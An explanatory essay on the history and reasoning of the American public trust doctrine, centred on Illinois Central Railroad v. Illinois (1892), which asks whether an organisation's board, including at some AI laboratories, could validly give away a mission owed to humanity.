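# The Public Trust Doctrine and Whether a Mission Owed to Humanity Can Be Given Away

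## What is a public trust, and where did the idea come from?

The public trust doctrine is a rule of American law that a state owns certain natural resources, above all navigable waters and the land beneath them, as trustee for the public. Even the state's legislature cannot freely give up control of them. The leading case is *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), a dispute over the bed of Lake Michigan at Chicago. Lawyers have since argued about the doctrine mainly in cases over shorelines, wetlands and rivers.

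The doctrine also bears on organisations, including some AI laboratories, that have publicly bound themselves to a mission of benefiting humanity. It raises the question of whether the board of such an organisation can validly give up that duty, or whether a public official can do so on the public's behalf. Part of the answer lies in the law of charitable trusts, which ties property to a public purpose. Public waters are worth studying because even a legislature, which can repeal nearly anything else it has done, cannot give away its duty over them.

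### An ordinary trust and a public one

Suppose Ruth leaves $40,000 to her friend Daniel, with instructions to spend it on the schooling of her niece Mina. Daniel is the trustee, Mina is the beneficiary and the money is the trust property. The bank treats the money as Daniel's, and only he can sign for it. But he owes Mina a duty of loyalty, which means he must use the money for her and not for himself. He may move it from a savings account into bonds, because the bonds replace the cash and Mina loses nothing, but he may not lend it to his own shop on easy terms or give it to a cousin. If he does, Mina can take him to court. Once she is an adult and understands what she is giving up, she can also end the duty herself by releasing him from it.

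In a public trust, the state takes Daniel's place and the public takes Mina's. Nobody like Ruth wrote any instructions, so judges have to work out the terms from history and custom. The trust property is a riverbed or a harbour, and no sum in bonds is an obvious substitute for it. The beneficiaries are everyone in the state, perhaps including people not yet born, so they cannot all sign a release. The trustee also makes the law, so a legislature can try to pass a statute excusing the state from its duty, which Daniel could not do.

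### The soil and the water above it

English lawyers had a scheme for dividing up rights in water long before American courts spoke of a public trust. It came from *De Jure Maris*, a treatise on the law of the sea that the judge Sir Matthew Hale wrote in about 1670. Early American lawyers treated the book almost as law. A note to the New York Supreme Court's *Ex parte Jennings* (1826) reprints four of its chapters, with the remark that neither sovereign nor subject seemed to have any appeal from it.

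*The Public Trust Doctrine and Federal Condemnation* (Malley and Silverstein, 1991) sets out Hale's scheme of three rights. The *jus privatum* is private title to the soil. The *jus publicum* is the general public's right to use the water, such as for sailing. The *jus regium* is the ruler's right to manage the resource for the public's benefit. It resembles the American police power, a state's general power to make laws for health, safety, morals and order. The king could convey the *jus privatum* to a subject, but the new owner took the soil with the *jus publicum* still attached.

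Hale's own chapters describe many private owners. Fresh rivers ordinarily belonged to the people who owned the banks, each out to the middle of the stream. But if boats used such a river to travel between towns, it was a public highway whoever owned the bed, and the authorities could prosecute an owner who blocked it with weirs or piles. Hale presumed that the king owned the bed of the sea and its tidal arms, along with the shore between the ordinary high and low water marks. The common people had a liberty to fish in these waters, except where the king or a subject had gained an exclusive right. Hale added that the shore was commonly part of the neighbouring manor, so he plainly did not think the Crown had to keep it.

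A public right of passage over land protects a use of the land, whereas a ban on selling the land protects the owner's continuing control of it. If a public road crosses a farm, the farmer can still sell the farm. The buyer gets the fields and any coal under the road, but has to leave the road open. Under a ban on sale, the farmer's deed would have no effect, or the farmer could cancel it later, even if the buyer intended to keep the road open.

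Applied to a mission, a rule modelled on the road would let a board sell the whole organisation to anyone who remained bound to serve the public in some stated way, whereas only a rule modelled on the ban would stop the board from handing over control.

According to Kearney and Merrill (2004), in *The Origins of the American Public Trust Doctrine*, court decisions and treatises before 1892 suggested that a sovereign could alienate, or transfer away, the land under navigable water. The land would remain subject to a public easement, which is a right to use land that someone else owns.

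Present-day writers who disagree about how broad the doctrine should be still accept that the public's right can follow land into private hands. Blumm and Engel, who defend a broad doctrine in *Proprietary and Sovereign Public Trust* (2019), argue that it has both a land-ownership side and a sovereign side. Under the sovereign side, the state must protect public access even to resources that no government owns, and they fault Oregon for claiming that it has no trust duties where it has no title. Huffman wants a narrow doctrine, but in *Why Liberating the Public Trust Doctrine Is Bad for the Public* (2015) he too describes the traditional version as a common right to navigate and fish, which public and private owners alike have a duty not to obstruct. If the public's right can survive a sale, a ban on sale needs some further justification.

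### Justinian and Magna Carta

The usual history of the doctrine starts with the *Institutes*, a textbook of Roman law that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. *A Short History of the Public Trust Doctrine* (Ryan, 2020) tells this history sympathetically and quotes the famous sentence that the air, running water, the sea and the seashore are by nature common to everyone. The less famous lines that follow, as translated in *The Public Trust Doctrine* (Young, 2021), allow anyone to approach the shore so long as he keeps away from villas, monuments and buildings. They also allow everyone to fish in rivers and ports, tie a boat to the trees on a riverbank and unload cargo there. These are all rights of use. The passage contains no ban on sale, and the villas suggest that some of the shore was already privately owned.

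Young thinks that Roman practice was even further from the modern doctrine. "Common to all" meant open to the first taker, so anyone who claimed a piece of shore made it private. Someone shut out of a port or navigable river could ask for an injunction, but the provincial governor decided whether to grant it. Until very late in the empire, the Romans also did not distinguish the emperor's own property from what he held for the people. Young takes most of this from Huffman and from Patrick Deveney, whose 1976 article is the starting point for nearly all the sceptics, so the essay is a useful summary of their case but not independent evidence for it.

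The usual story then moves to Magna Carta, which in 1215 ordered the removal of fish weirs from the Thames, the Medway and other English rivers, and limited the king's power to close off riverbanks. Ryan reads the weir clause as in effect making navigable rivers a commons for fishing and navigation. Huffman reads both clauses as favours to landowners, because the Crown had been making them pay for works that served the king's fishing trips, and downstream weirs kept fish from reaching their exclusive fisheries. Hale's explanation of the weir clause as a measure against obstacles to boats partly supports Ryan, since the passage of boats is a public right in the full sense. But it is still only a right of passage, and Hale applied it to rivers with private beds.

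### The oyster beds of the Raritan

The Supreme Court of New Jersey was the first American court to speak of a limit on sale, in *Arnold v. Mundy* (1821), a dispute over an oyster bed. Arnold owned a farm on the Raritan River at Perth Amboy. He had staked off a bed about fifty yards beyond the low water mark and planted oysters on it. To strengthen his claim, he obtained a survey of the bed in 1818 from the proprietors of East Jersey, a body of landowners who traced their title to Charles II's 1664 grant to his brother, the Duke of York. Mundy and others then openly took oysters from the bed to test the claim, and Arnold sued for trespass.

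Chief Justice Andrew Kirkpatrick ruled against Arnold because the proprietors had never had the right to sell the oyster bed. He reasoned that most of a nation's property is privately owned, and that some of the rest, such as a royal forest, supports the treasury. The remainder is common property, such as running water, the sea and the fish, which each citizen may use directly. A whole people cannot conveniently hold title to a river, so the sovereign holds it, but only for the sake of the common use. The king therefore could not turn common property into private property. The duke received it as governor of the colony, not as a landowner. It went back to the Crown when the proprietors gave up their powers of government, and it passed to the people of New Jersey at the Revolution.

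Kirkpatrick then wrote that the legislature could build harbours and dams, bank off the water and reclaim the shore, and plant oysters. It could also authorise private people to do these things, and reward them with tolls, rents or "exclusive and temporary enjoyments". But it could not "make a direct and absolute grant of the waters of the state" that would deprive all the citizens of their common right. Later lawyers have often quoted that sentence, and Huffman (1989), in *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Mississippi*, complains with some justice that they leave out the broad powers listed before it.

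The sentence is also weaker as authority because Kirkpatrick did not need to say what the legislature could grant. Nobody in the case relied on a grant from the legislature. His English materials did not settle the point either. Mundy's lawyers had argued that the king alone could not take away the people's right "without the aid of the other branches of the legislature", which is a limit on a king who acts without Parliament. Kirkpatrick extended that limit to an elected legislature by appealing to the law of nature and to the constitution of a well-ordered society, but he said little about why either required it.

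Kearney and Merrill report that the courts of his own state, New Jersey, effectively repudiated *Arnold*. In *Bell v. Gough* in 1852, a New Jersey judge treated the English common law as beyond dispute and asked whether the state had ever adopted its rules about land beside the sea and navigable rivers.

The dispute over the Raritan reached the US Supreme Court in *Martin v. Waddell* (1842). Waddell's tenant claimed a hundred acres under the water through the proprietors, as Arnold had. Martin and his associates claimed the exclusive right to take oysters there under an 1824 New Jersey statute. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for the majority, ruled for Martin. He reasoned that the royal charter founded a political community and should not be read like a deed between private parties. The waters passed to the duke with the powers of government, under the same trust that had bound the king,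 and later passed to the state.

Malley and Silverstein take the case to mean that the duke could not sell the lands free of the trust because the king could not have done so. Taney did not go that far. He observed that English judges seemed to have decided that the king could no longer grant an exclusive fishery, but he did not rule on the question himself because he could decide the case on the meaning of the charter. He also wrote that grants by the people of a state stand on different principles from grants by the Crown, which makes *Martin* an awkward precedent for limiting a legislature. Kearney and Merrill conclude that the trust Taney had in mind was mainly a public right of access for fishing, which is again an easement.

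As Huffman points out, the winning side in *Martin* held its oyster beds by a grant from the New Jersey legislature. Justice Smith Thompson, who dissented, thought this hard to square with *Arnold* because he did not see how the state could let out the beds for exclusive use if they had to stay common to all citizens. One possible answer is that beds rented from the state seem to be one of the temporary enjoyments on Kirkpatrick's list. On that view, the public could lose the everyday use of a particular bed while the state kept its authority over it. This is nearly the reverse of an easement, and it is the closest either New Jersey case comes to the later doctrine.

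### How old is the ban on sale?

Many lawyers have claimed that the whole doctrine is old, including the rule that no state can abdicate its trust forever, but the historians who have looked for such a rule have not found it. Malley and Silverstein write that the rule rests firmly on the principles of English common law. Deveney, however, wrote that the early common law had no idea of lands "held inalienably by the Crown" for common use (quoted in Kearney and Merrill). He also wrote that Roman law was "innocent of the idea of trusts" (quoted in Huffman).

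Huffman writes that after the Norman Conquest the Crown held the foreshore as private property and over the centuries transferred a great deal of it to others. He says the presumption that the king owned the shore, in which some modern lawyers see a trust, began as a way for the Crown to claim land from long-standing holders who could not produce a royal grant, and then sell it for profit. Huffman is partisan, since he wants courts to leave private titles alone. But a history of sales is hard to explain if the law forbade them, and Hale's remarks about manors also suggest that the law allowed them.

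Ryan's survey of the other side contains some support for continuity. The classicist Bruce Frier, as Ryan reports, sees a likeness between the modern trust, which splits ownership between trustee and beneficiary, and the Roman treatment of large rivers and the seashore, which the public owned and everybody enjoyed. J.B. Ruhl and Thomas McGinn doubt that the Romans had environmental aims, but think the principle in the *Institutes* is probably older than Justinian. Ryan also replies to the point about the barons that Magna Carta later inspired universal civil rights, whatever its drafters wanted. This evidence concerns the age of the public's right to use the water, which even Huffman largely concedes for fishing and navigation, but it doesn't show that a Roman or English sovereign was unable to sell the bed.

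The closest English precedent for the ban is the rule Taney mentioned against new royal grants of exclusive fisheries. But that rule covered only fishing, not the soil, and it did not bind Parliament. American states inherited the powers of both Crown and Parliament, as Malley and Silverstein note, so the English rule, adopted unchanged, would have left a state legislature about as free as Parliament had been.

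Young doubts that the bad history will bring down the doctrine, because American courts have built on it for two centuries and the Supreme Court would have to overturn many decisions to abandon it. Young may well be right about the courts. But anyone who wants to extend the rule to a new kind of duty needs a reason other than its age, and that reason has to come from American law. Kearney and Merrill call the ban an innovation and trace its first important and lasting statement to the Supreme Court's 1892 decision about the Chicago lakefront.

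## What did Illinois Central decide?

In *Illinois Central*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Illinois still owned more than 1,000 acres of lakebed that its legislature had granted to a railroad. The legislature itself had repealed the grant nearly twenty years before the ruling, and the Court had to decide whether the repeal was valid. Lawyers often describe the case, inaccurately, as one in which judges stopped a legislature from giving away a harbour.

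### The Lake Front Act

In the 1860s Chicago's harbour was the Chicago River, a narrow stream crowded with ships. Almost everyone agreed that the city needed an outer harbour, with docks built out into Lake Michigan. The Illinois Central Railroad already occupied much of the lakefront. In 1852 the city had let the company bring its tracks in along the shore, on condition that it build a breakwater to protect the city. It laid the tracks on piles in the water. Further north, it bought the lakeside lots and filled in the shallows for its depot and piers.

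Early in 1869 Chicago asked the state legislature for the harbour. According to King's *A Change in Precedent*, the city wanted title to the lakebed for a league from the shore, control of the wharves and their revenue, and a strip of land beside Michigan Avenue. It offered the state nothing in return. The railroad's supporters replaced the city's proposal with a bill that gave the company a large part of the lakebed.

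Governor John Palmer vetoed the bill. He accepted that the state owned the lakebed and could sell it, but objected that the company would have no duty to build anything and the state would have no supervision over the works. The House overrode him by 52 votes to 31 and the Senate by 14 to 11, which was enough because Illinois then required only a simple majority. The Lake Front Act became law on 16 April 1869.

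The Act gave the railroad the state's title to the lakebed for a mile out from its tracks and breakwater. The railroad held the land "in fee", which means full ownership, but it could not sell the fee, obstruct the harbour or impair the public right of navigation. The legislature kept its power to regulate the rates for using wharves and docks, and the company had to pay the state 7 per cent of its gross receipts from the lakebed, as it already did for its railway.

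The state was to receive only the 7 per cent levy for the lakebed. A separate part of the Act sold land on the shore to the Illinois Central and two other railroads for $800,000, as the site for a passenger depot. Kearney and Merrill point out that some later writing has mistaken this sum for the price of the harbour.

### The repeal and the lawsuit

The company got little use out of the grant. The city refused the first payment for the depot site, and in 1869 the federal government obtained an injunction against building there. The government sued again in 1871, over the harbour. The company settled in January 1872 by agreeing to build only inside a line that the Secretary of War had approved. Kearney and Merrill write that the settlement reduced the company's control to a modest area around its existing works, although lawyers still describe the grant as 1,000 acres.

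Meanwhile, falling crop prices had turned Illinois farmers against the railroads, whose freight charges they thought unfair. Legislators denounced the Lake Front Act as a fraud and voted to repeal it, by 127 to 5 in the House and 31 to 11 in the Senate. The repeal became law on 15 April 1873. It was largely a symbolic rebuke, because the economy was too weak for anyone to start building a harbour and the legislators had no other plan for one.

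Ten years later the state's attorney general sued to establish who owned the lakebed. The railroad had a strong defence in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), where the Supreme Court held that a state could not repeal a completed grant of land because the Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. King notes that in both cases a legislature made a large grant, the public was outraged, and a later legislature repealed it. If the Lake Front Act was an ordinary grant of land, the repeal was void.

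Justice John Marshall Harlan heard the case in a lower federal court and ruled for the state in 1888. He treated the Act as merely a revocable licence to improve the harbour. Kearney and Merrill find this hard to reconcile with the Act's use of the word "fee" and with the money the company had spent in reliance on the grant.

The railroad appealed to the Supreme Court, where seven of the nine justices took part. The chief justice did not take part because he had been a lawyer in the case, and Justice Blatchford did not because he owned shares in the railroad. Harlan reviewed his own decision, as the custom of the time allowed. Justice Stephen Field delivered the majority's opinion on 5 December 1892.

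### Field's opinion

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Field first held that a state owns the bed of the Great Lakes just as it owns the land under tidal waters. The state may dispose of that land when it can do so "without substantial impairment of the interest of the public in the waters".

Field then asked whether the legislature had the power to make a grant that let the railroad hold the submerged lands "against any future exercise of power over them by the state". The company's lawyers had presented the Act as an absolute conveyance, and he judged it on those terms.

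Field's answer depended on the kind of title the state had. Illinois held some land for sale, but it held the lakebed in trust so that the people could sail, trade and fish without interference from private parties. He also thought that whoever owned the soil would control the water above it once they put the soil to use. Docks have to stand on the lakebed, so its owner can decide where ships unload.

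Field then compared the trust to the police power. A legislature may let a city exercise that power for a time but can always take it back. Similarly, he wrote, a state cannot place its trust over navigable waters beyond its own control. He added that one legislature cannot sell the discretion of its successors.

Justice Field made two exceptions. The state can lose control of "such parcels as are used in promoting the interests of the public therein", such as sites for wharves, docks and piers, and of parcels that it can dispose of "without any substantial impairment of the public interest in the lands and waters remaining". A parcel only has to meet one of these tests. A site for a busy public pier could meet the first because the pier helps shipping, while a patch of useless mudflat could meet the second because the public doesn't need it, even if the buyer did nothing for shipping. Judges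 assess impairment by looking at the lands and waters that are left, so the public may lose the parcel itself completely.

Field was inconsistent about how much harm a sale could do. In some passages, he ruled out a sale only if the impairment was substantial. In others, he allowed a sale only "without impairment of the public interest in what remains", or "without detriment" to it. Read literally, those phrases would rule out a sale that did any harm.

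Justice Field was also vague about what happens to a grant that fails. He wrote that a court would hold it, "if not absolutely void on its face, as subject to revocation". If the grant was void, the railroad had never owned the lakebed, but if it was only revocable, the railroad had owned it from 1869 until the state repealed the Act in 1873. Field did not have to choose, because the repeal meant that the state won either way.

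If a board's surrender of its mission is void, the duty continues whether or not anyone objects. If the surrender is only revocable, it stands until someone revokes it, and a private organisation may have nobody with the power to do so.

Field remarked that there might be expenses for improvements "which the state ought to pay", but he did not decide the question, and the railroad had not asked for compensation in this case. Kearney and Merrill report that the legal scholar James Rasband connects the remark to a nineteenth-century rule that protected people who built on land they wrongly believed to be theirs. The rule covered only builders who had acted in good faith, so Rasband infers that Field did not think the railroad had obtained the grant corruptly. One sentence is thin evidence for that inference, but it does suggest that a state might owe something to a company that had built in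 reliance on a failed grant.

Field admitted that he could not cite any case in which a court had struck down a similar grant. He said this was because no state had ever let a private corporation take control of a great city's harbour. He relied on older decisions to show that the trust existed, including *Martin v. Waddell* and Kirkpatrick's sentence in *Arnold v. Mundy* about absolute grants. He did not mention that the New Jersey courts had since abandoned *Arnold*, and he may not have known.

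Most of this argument came from a brief by John S. Miller, the lawyer for the city of Chicago. Kearney and Merrill found no reply to the trust argument in either of the railroad's two long briefs. The Court therefore adopted a new limit on the power of every state legislature without a written answer from the losing side. Chicago was an odd source for the argument. When a newspaper made a similar claim in 1869, a reader pointed out in a letter that the city itself had been asking the state for the harbour.

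### Why the safeguards were not enough

Field gave little weight to the conditions in the Act, which were the railroad's best evidence that the public had kept the rights that mattered. The Act barred the company from selling the fee, but the company could still lease the lakebed for any period and renew the lease whenever it liked. A tenant with a renewable ninety-nine-year lease is in much the same position as a buyer. The ban on obstructing navigation added nothing, because the company already had no right to obstruct it.

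Field did not separately address the state's power to regulate rates, the strongest of the safeguards, but his general complaint applies to it. The company could "delay indefinitely the improvement of the harbor", or build as many docks as it chose, wherever it chose, and rent them out on its own terms. The state could limit what a ship paid at a dock, but the Act gave it no power to make the company build one. A company chartered to run trains would in practice manage the harbour of Chicago for its own profit.

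Palmer had made nearly the same complaint in his veto, but he thought better terms would fix it, including a deadline for building the docks and a say for the state in the plans. Field objected to the loss of "general control", so a grant that left the state in charge of the important decisions might have survived. Field's opinion does not settle this, because the railroad had claimed the right to build whatever it wanted.

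A board that handed over its organisation could attach similar conditions, such as forbidding the new owner to act against the mission or to resell the organisation. On Field's reasoning, these conditions would be weak protection, because the new owner could meet both and still do nothing for the mission. The board would also have given up its power to decide what the mission required as circumstances changed.

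Field supported his conclusion with the size of the grant. It was more than three times the area of the outer harbour that the federal government was then enclosing, and as large as all the merchandise docks along the Thames in London. He also argued that nobody would tolerate a transfer of the harbour to a foreign state, and that the same objections applied to a private corporation. This comparison is weak because the railroad, unlike a foreign state, was an Illinois corporation that had to obey Illinois law.

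### Shiras's dissent

Justice George Shiras dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court, joined by Justices Gray and Brown. He thought a state owned its submerged lands as completely as any other public land. He could quote the Court's own earlier decisions, including a New Jersey case in which the justices had written that a state could grant land below the high water mark even to someone who owned nothing on the shore.

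Shiras based his main argument on Field's concession that a legislature may grant small parcels of lakebed. If it may, he reasoned, then it has the power to grant lakebed, and he did not see how the validity of a grant could depend on "the size of the parcel granted". He thought legislators should decide how much to grant and judge how the grant would affect the remaining water. Even if some limit existed, he doubted that this grant had crossed it, because the tract was small compared with the rest of the lake and a great railroad needed more and more room for its terminals.

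Shiras also denied that the public had lost any of its rights. He said the company could not lawfully obstruct the harbour and held the lakebed subject to the same sovereign powers as any other landowner. It would be "time enough" to invoke the public's rights when the railroad tried to disregard them. In effect, he treated the public's interest as a right of use that had survived the transfer, which is close to how English lawyers had understood it.

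Shiras wrote that if Illinois regretted the bargain, it could condemn the land, meaning take it by legal process and pay for it. Until then, the Constitution bound the state to its contract. He also noticed that Illinois was not acting much like a trustee. In its complaint, the state said that the railroad's claim was getting in the way of "an advantageous sale" and asked for the right to dispose of the harbour "at its pleasure".

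Field's test partly answers this, because it was about control of the harbour, and acreage was only evidence of control. Fifty acres at the mouth of the Chicago River might give their owner far more influence over shipping than a thousand acres in the middle of Lake Michigan. But that does not explain why judges should decide how much control is too much. Field warned that the railroad's position would put every harbour "at the mercy of a majority of the legislature". Shiras could have replied that most public property is already in that situation.

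The point about condemnation is harder for Field to answer. If a state can always force a sale and buy its harbour back, no legislature can lose it forever, and at worst it leaves its successors with a large bill. On that view, the justices were disagreeing about who should pay for a bad grant, the taxpayers of Illinois or a railroad that had dealt with their elected representatives. The argument is weaker for a private organisation, because a board that gives up control cannot force the new owner to sell it back.

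### What the railroad's letters show

For most of the next century, lawyers took the facts of the case from Field's opinion. Joseph Sax, whose 1970 article made the doctrine a tool of environmental law, found no good reason for the Lake Front Act and treated it as a clear example of a special interest capturing a legislature. Richard Epstein, who favours private property and markets, thought the grant might have made economic sense but also suspected that the railroad had used its influence to underpay. Kearney and Merrill checked this account against the railroad's surviving letters, newspapers, legal opinions and government reports.

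They found that the company mainly wanted to protect what it had already built. Promoters had been trying since 1867 to get the lakebed from the legislature, and a rival who owned the water beyond the tracks could have cut the railroad off from the lake. In June 1869 the chairman, William Osborn, wrote to London that the existing depot grounds would be large enough for another ten or fifteen years. "What we were determined to prevent," he explained, "was the taking possession by anyone else" of the lake outside them.

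Osborn had reason to sound modest in that letter because he was reassuring shareholders who had read hostile newspaper reports. In April, just after the vote, he had told them the undertaking would be "very remunerative". When the city offered that summer to divide the outer harbour, the company's president, John Douglas, wrote that "we cannot relinquish one foot". He may have feared a rival, because the tracks ran along the part of the shore the city wanted. He may also have had a good sense of what the harbour would be worth. The letters make the defensive motive believable but don't rule out ambition.

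Kearney and Merrill also found that legislators had public reasons for supporting the Act. The grant began south of the river mouth and would have left the many docks along the river under others' control, although Field wrote as though the railroad would control the entire harbour. The new harbour would have been like a private toll road beside a crowded public highway. Nobody in the debates expected the state to build the harbour, and even the city planned to lease the lakebed to private builders.

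Legislators were therefore choosing between the railroad and the city as landlord, and the railroad's bill was better for the state treasury. If the new docks had taken in $1 million a year, the levy would have brought the state $70,000, while Chicago's plan offered it nothing. Members from outside the Chicago region supported the bill by 47 to 23 in the House and 13 to 7 in the Senate. Members from Chicago's county opposed it by 5 to 2 and 2 to 0. These votes are consistent with an ordinary quarrel between a big city and the rest of its state. The Act may still have been a bad bargain, because the company had no duty to build and there is little evidence that it wanted the compromise the city proposed after Palmer's veto.

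The evidence on bribery is less favorable to the railroad. In January 1869 Douglas told Osborn that he would accept success "at almost any reasonable expense". In February he wrote that above all they must keep to themselves "the steps taken to secure it". The company's chief lobbyist, Alonzo Mack, later sued to be paid for his "services" in getting the bill passed, but he died before the trial. In 1873 a former legislator claimed that votes had cost between $25 and $20,000, though he had backed a competing bill and lost. Legislators proposed investigations in 1869 and 1873, and the company lobbied against the second.

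Critics had accused the railroad of disguising bribes as legal fees, but the lawyers in the legislature voted much as everyone else did, which is some evidence against the charge. Kearney and Merrill conclude that the company probably used corrupt means. Nobody proved it in court, and Illinois offered no proof of fraud, although fraud would have been a more familiar reason for cancelling a grant. Field's rule does not depend on corruption either. He mentioned that people had criticised how the Act was passed, but his reasoning would apply just as well to a grant by honest legislators who believed it was good for the public.

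### What the railroad kept, and the "fable"

The railroad kept everything it had built and lost the right to expand further into the lake, which is a smaller loss than the fame of the case suggests. Field let it keep its tracks along the shore. He also accepted that an owner of land touching the lake could build piers out to the point where the water became navigable, and he sent the case back for a trial judge to decide whether the company's piers extended past that point. The judge found in 1896 that they did not, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1902. In 1900 the Court had rejected the company's last attempt to claim more of the lakebed, which relied on its 1851 charter.

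Salzmann argues in *The Geography of Jurisprudence* that Field wanted public control of the lakebed because it would guarantee shippers access to the port and help the economy grow. That fits his approval of grants for wharves and piers. He was not trying to keep the lake in its natural state. Nobody built the outer harbour, and much of the lakefront is now parkland, partly because of a rule other than the public trust doctrine. The federal government had marked part of the land on an 1839 map as ground to be kept free of buildings, so Montgomery Ward, who owned property facing the park, was able to win a series of injunctions against new buildings there.

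Kearney and Merrill call the usual story of the case a "fable". In that story, a greedy railroad corrupts a legislature into handing over a whole harbour with no benefit to the public, and the judges come to the rescue. Kearney and Merrill accept that the corruption was probably real, but they reject the rest. They take no position on whether the doctrine is a good idea, but they argue that the story can justify it only for someone who already believes in it for other reasons.

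Even if the whole story were true, it would only weakly support a general rule. It would show that one legislature made a bad grant and that another reversed it four years later, with the Court's approval. A rule that no legislature can make such a grant, even honestly and for good reasons, needs an argument about legislative power.

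## Why can a legislature not give the trust away?

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois*, Justice Field gave several reasons for his rule without choosing among them: Illinois had an unusual kind of title to the lakebed, it was a trustee, and a state cannot give up its powers of government. Later lawyers have argued instead that the limit comes with being a sovereign, that it follows from the federal Constitution, or that it is simply Illinois law. The source of the limit determines who could remove it. A state can change its own ordinary law, but if the limit is part of what it means to be a government, perhaps nobody can remove it.

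### Void or revocable

Field did not settle whether the grant of 1869 was void or only revocable. In 1913 the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld published terms that help distinguish the two. A person has a *power* if they can change someone's legal position by their own act, as an owner does by signing a deed. A person without that power has a *disability*, which is different from a duty. Suppose Daniel, the trustee of Mina's school money, has a duty not to sell her bonds. If he sells them anyway, he has done wrong, but the buyer may still own them. If he instead has a disability, his signature does not transfer the bonds to the buyer.

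If the legislature of 1869 lacked the power to transfer the harbour, the railroad never owned the lakebed. Had the company leased a dock site to a grain merchant in 1870, the lease would have been worthless from the start. The attorney general could have sued that same year without waiting for a repeal, and the repeal of 1873 would not have changed who owned the lakebed. The legislators of 1873 could not have upheld the grant even if they had wanted to, because they also lacked the power to transfer the harbour.

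If the state instead had a power to resume the land, the railroad owned it until the 1873 repeal ended its title, and the merchant's lease was good until then. If the repeal vote had failed, the railroad would still have owned the lakebed when the attorney general sued in 1883, and he would probably have lost. A later legislature could also have repeated the grant in 1875.

The power to take back a grant therefore does not stop a legislature from making one. The legislators of 1869 could give away the harbour but could not make the gift permanent. The rule protects later legislatures, and only if they choose to act. A legislature that approves of a grant, or whose members owe their seats to the company holding it, can leave the grant in place for a century.

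Field's words support both rules. Chase, in *The Illinois Central Public Trust Doctrine and Federal Common Law*, reads him as holding that the transfer was inoperative. But Field's final order upheld the repeal as effective for "restoring to the State" its earlier ownership, which implies that ownership had left the state. Field also called the state's power to resume the trust "incontrovertible". As a fallback, he added that if the Act had only made the railroad the state's agent for improving the harbour, the state's right to cancel the agency would be "unquestionable".

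Later courts have disagreed about whether the 1869 grant was void or revocable. *Equitable Compensation for Public Trust Takings* (Rasband, 1998) lists an Illinois decision from 1976 and a federal decision from 1990 that treated it as void, while the Supreme Court of California described it as revocable in 1980. In 1988 the Supreme Court of Alaska wrote that Illinois was free to revoke the grant because the state had never had the power to make it. This mixes the two rules, because a void grant conveys nothing that could be revoked.

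Rasband prefers the revocable reading, and his best evidence is Field's remark that a state "ought to pay" for some improvements. In 1885 Field had refused payment to a man who built on Dakota land he did not own, reasoning that a builder does not act in good faith if he knows he has no title and no legal way to get one. If settled law had made the 1869 grant void, the railroad would have been in much the same position, and Field should have thought the state owed it nothing. Payment makes more sense if the grant was valid until the state revoked it, because few people would build a pier on land the state could reclaim at will unless they expected to recover the cost. Field weakened the remark by adding "be that as it may", but the revocable reading also fits the case, since the Court was ruling on a repeal.

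### Did the state own what it sold?

The simplest ground for the rule is that Illinois could not sell the harbour because it never fully owned it. Field's contrast between the lakebed and land held for sale suggests this reasoning. As Chase explains, Field started from the principle that new states enter the Union on an equal footing with the original ones. The original states had taken over the beds of their tidal waters from the Crown, subject to the Crown's trusts and limitations, so Illinois held the bed of Lake Michigan on the same terms. Since a seller cannot pass on more than he has, the grant was void. Whoever holds the rest of the title could lift the limit. Presumably that is the people of the state, who could give the harbour away by amending their constitution, even though their legislature could not.

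Shiras, in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), answered with a passage from *Weber v. Harbor Commissioners* (1873). The Court had written in *Weber* that California gained "absolute property in, and dominion and sovereignty over," the soils under its tidal waters, along with the right to dispose of them. Field, who wrote the *Weber* opinion, replied that judges' general remarks about absolute ownership must be read with the facts of each case in mind. His reply is fair as far as it goes, because *Weber* concerned one man's wharf in San Francisco, not a whole harbour.

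Field's own exceptions are a bigger problem for this ground. He accepted that a state can sell a wharf site and that the buyer then owns it. But if the state's title is good enough to sell one acre, and then another, no particular acre has a defective title. The limit seems to depend on how much the state sells and for what purpose, so it looks more like a limit on government power than a gap in ownership.

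Supporters of the doctrine have a practical reason to keep the language of limited title. The Fourteenth Amendment requires a state to pay for private property that it takes. If the public's right existed before the buyer's, they argue, the buyer never owned what he claims to have lost, so the state owes him nothing. Rasband thinks this is a way around the Amendment. Before 1892, he writes, lawyers generally believed that a state could grant submerged land if it used clear words, and even Illinois's lawyers admitted in their brief that there was "much apparent authority favoring the power". A buyer could hardly have known about the limit if the state's own lawyers doubted it.

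This is a strong objection to what happened to the grant of 1869. It is much weaker for anyone who has bought a harbour since 1892, because *Illinois Central* is one of the best-known decisions in American property law and a careful buyer would offer less to allow for the risk. Rasband proposes a compromise for old and new grants alike, in which the state takes back the land without compensation but pays for what the holder has built on it. Under that rule, the state would have owed a modest sum in *Illinois Central*. The railroad said it had spent more than $200,000 in reliance on the Act before the repeal, while the state denied that the company had built anything substantial by then.

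### What ordinary trust law would do

Field also wrote, in language that resembles trust law, that the trust "cannot be relinquished by a transfer of the property". But ordinary trust law mostly imposes duties on trustees rather than limiting their legal power to transfer property. If Daniel sells bonds he holds in trust for Mina to a stranger who pays full price and knows nothing of the trust, the stranger normally keeps them and Mina has to sue Daniel. She can recover the bonds only from a recipient who knew about the trust or paid nothing. A rule borrowed from trust law would therefore make a bad grant at most revocable, and only against some recipients.

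The railroad would have been one of those buyers. It knew that the lakebed had been public, and Rasband doubts that it gave anything real in exchange, since it might never have earned any money from the lakebed to share with the state. Trust law would also support Field's remark about improvements. Under the standard American summary of trust law, which Rasband cites, someone who receives trust property as a gift and improves it without knowing of the trust has to return it only if the beneficiary's side repays the expense.

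On this ground, anyone who can excuse an ordinary trustee could undo the limit. That includes the beneficiaries, if they all agree, and the person who created the trust, if that person kept the right to change it. A court can also sometimes approve a sale that the terms of a trust forbid. Judges could therefore authorise a transfer that legislators could not make by themselves, which is an odd result for a public harbour.

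Huffman denies that the doctrine belongs to trust law. A trust needs someone to create it and set its terms. In a republic that could only be the people, who are also the beneficiaries and who act as trustee through their elected officials. He concludes that the arrangement "makes absolutely no sense in trust law terms". He overstates the law, because a person who creates a trust can also be its trustee or one of its beneficiaries. The law does rule out a trust whose only trustee is also its only beneficiary, but the voters of Illinois are not the same people as their legislators, and the residents of 1869 are not the same people as those of 1892.

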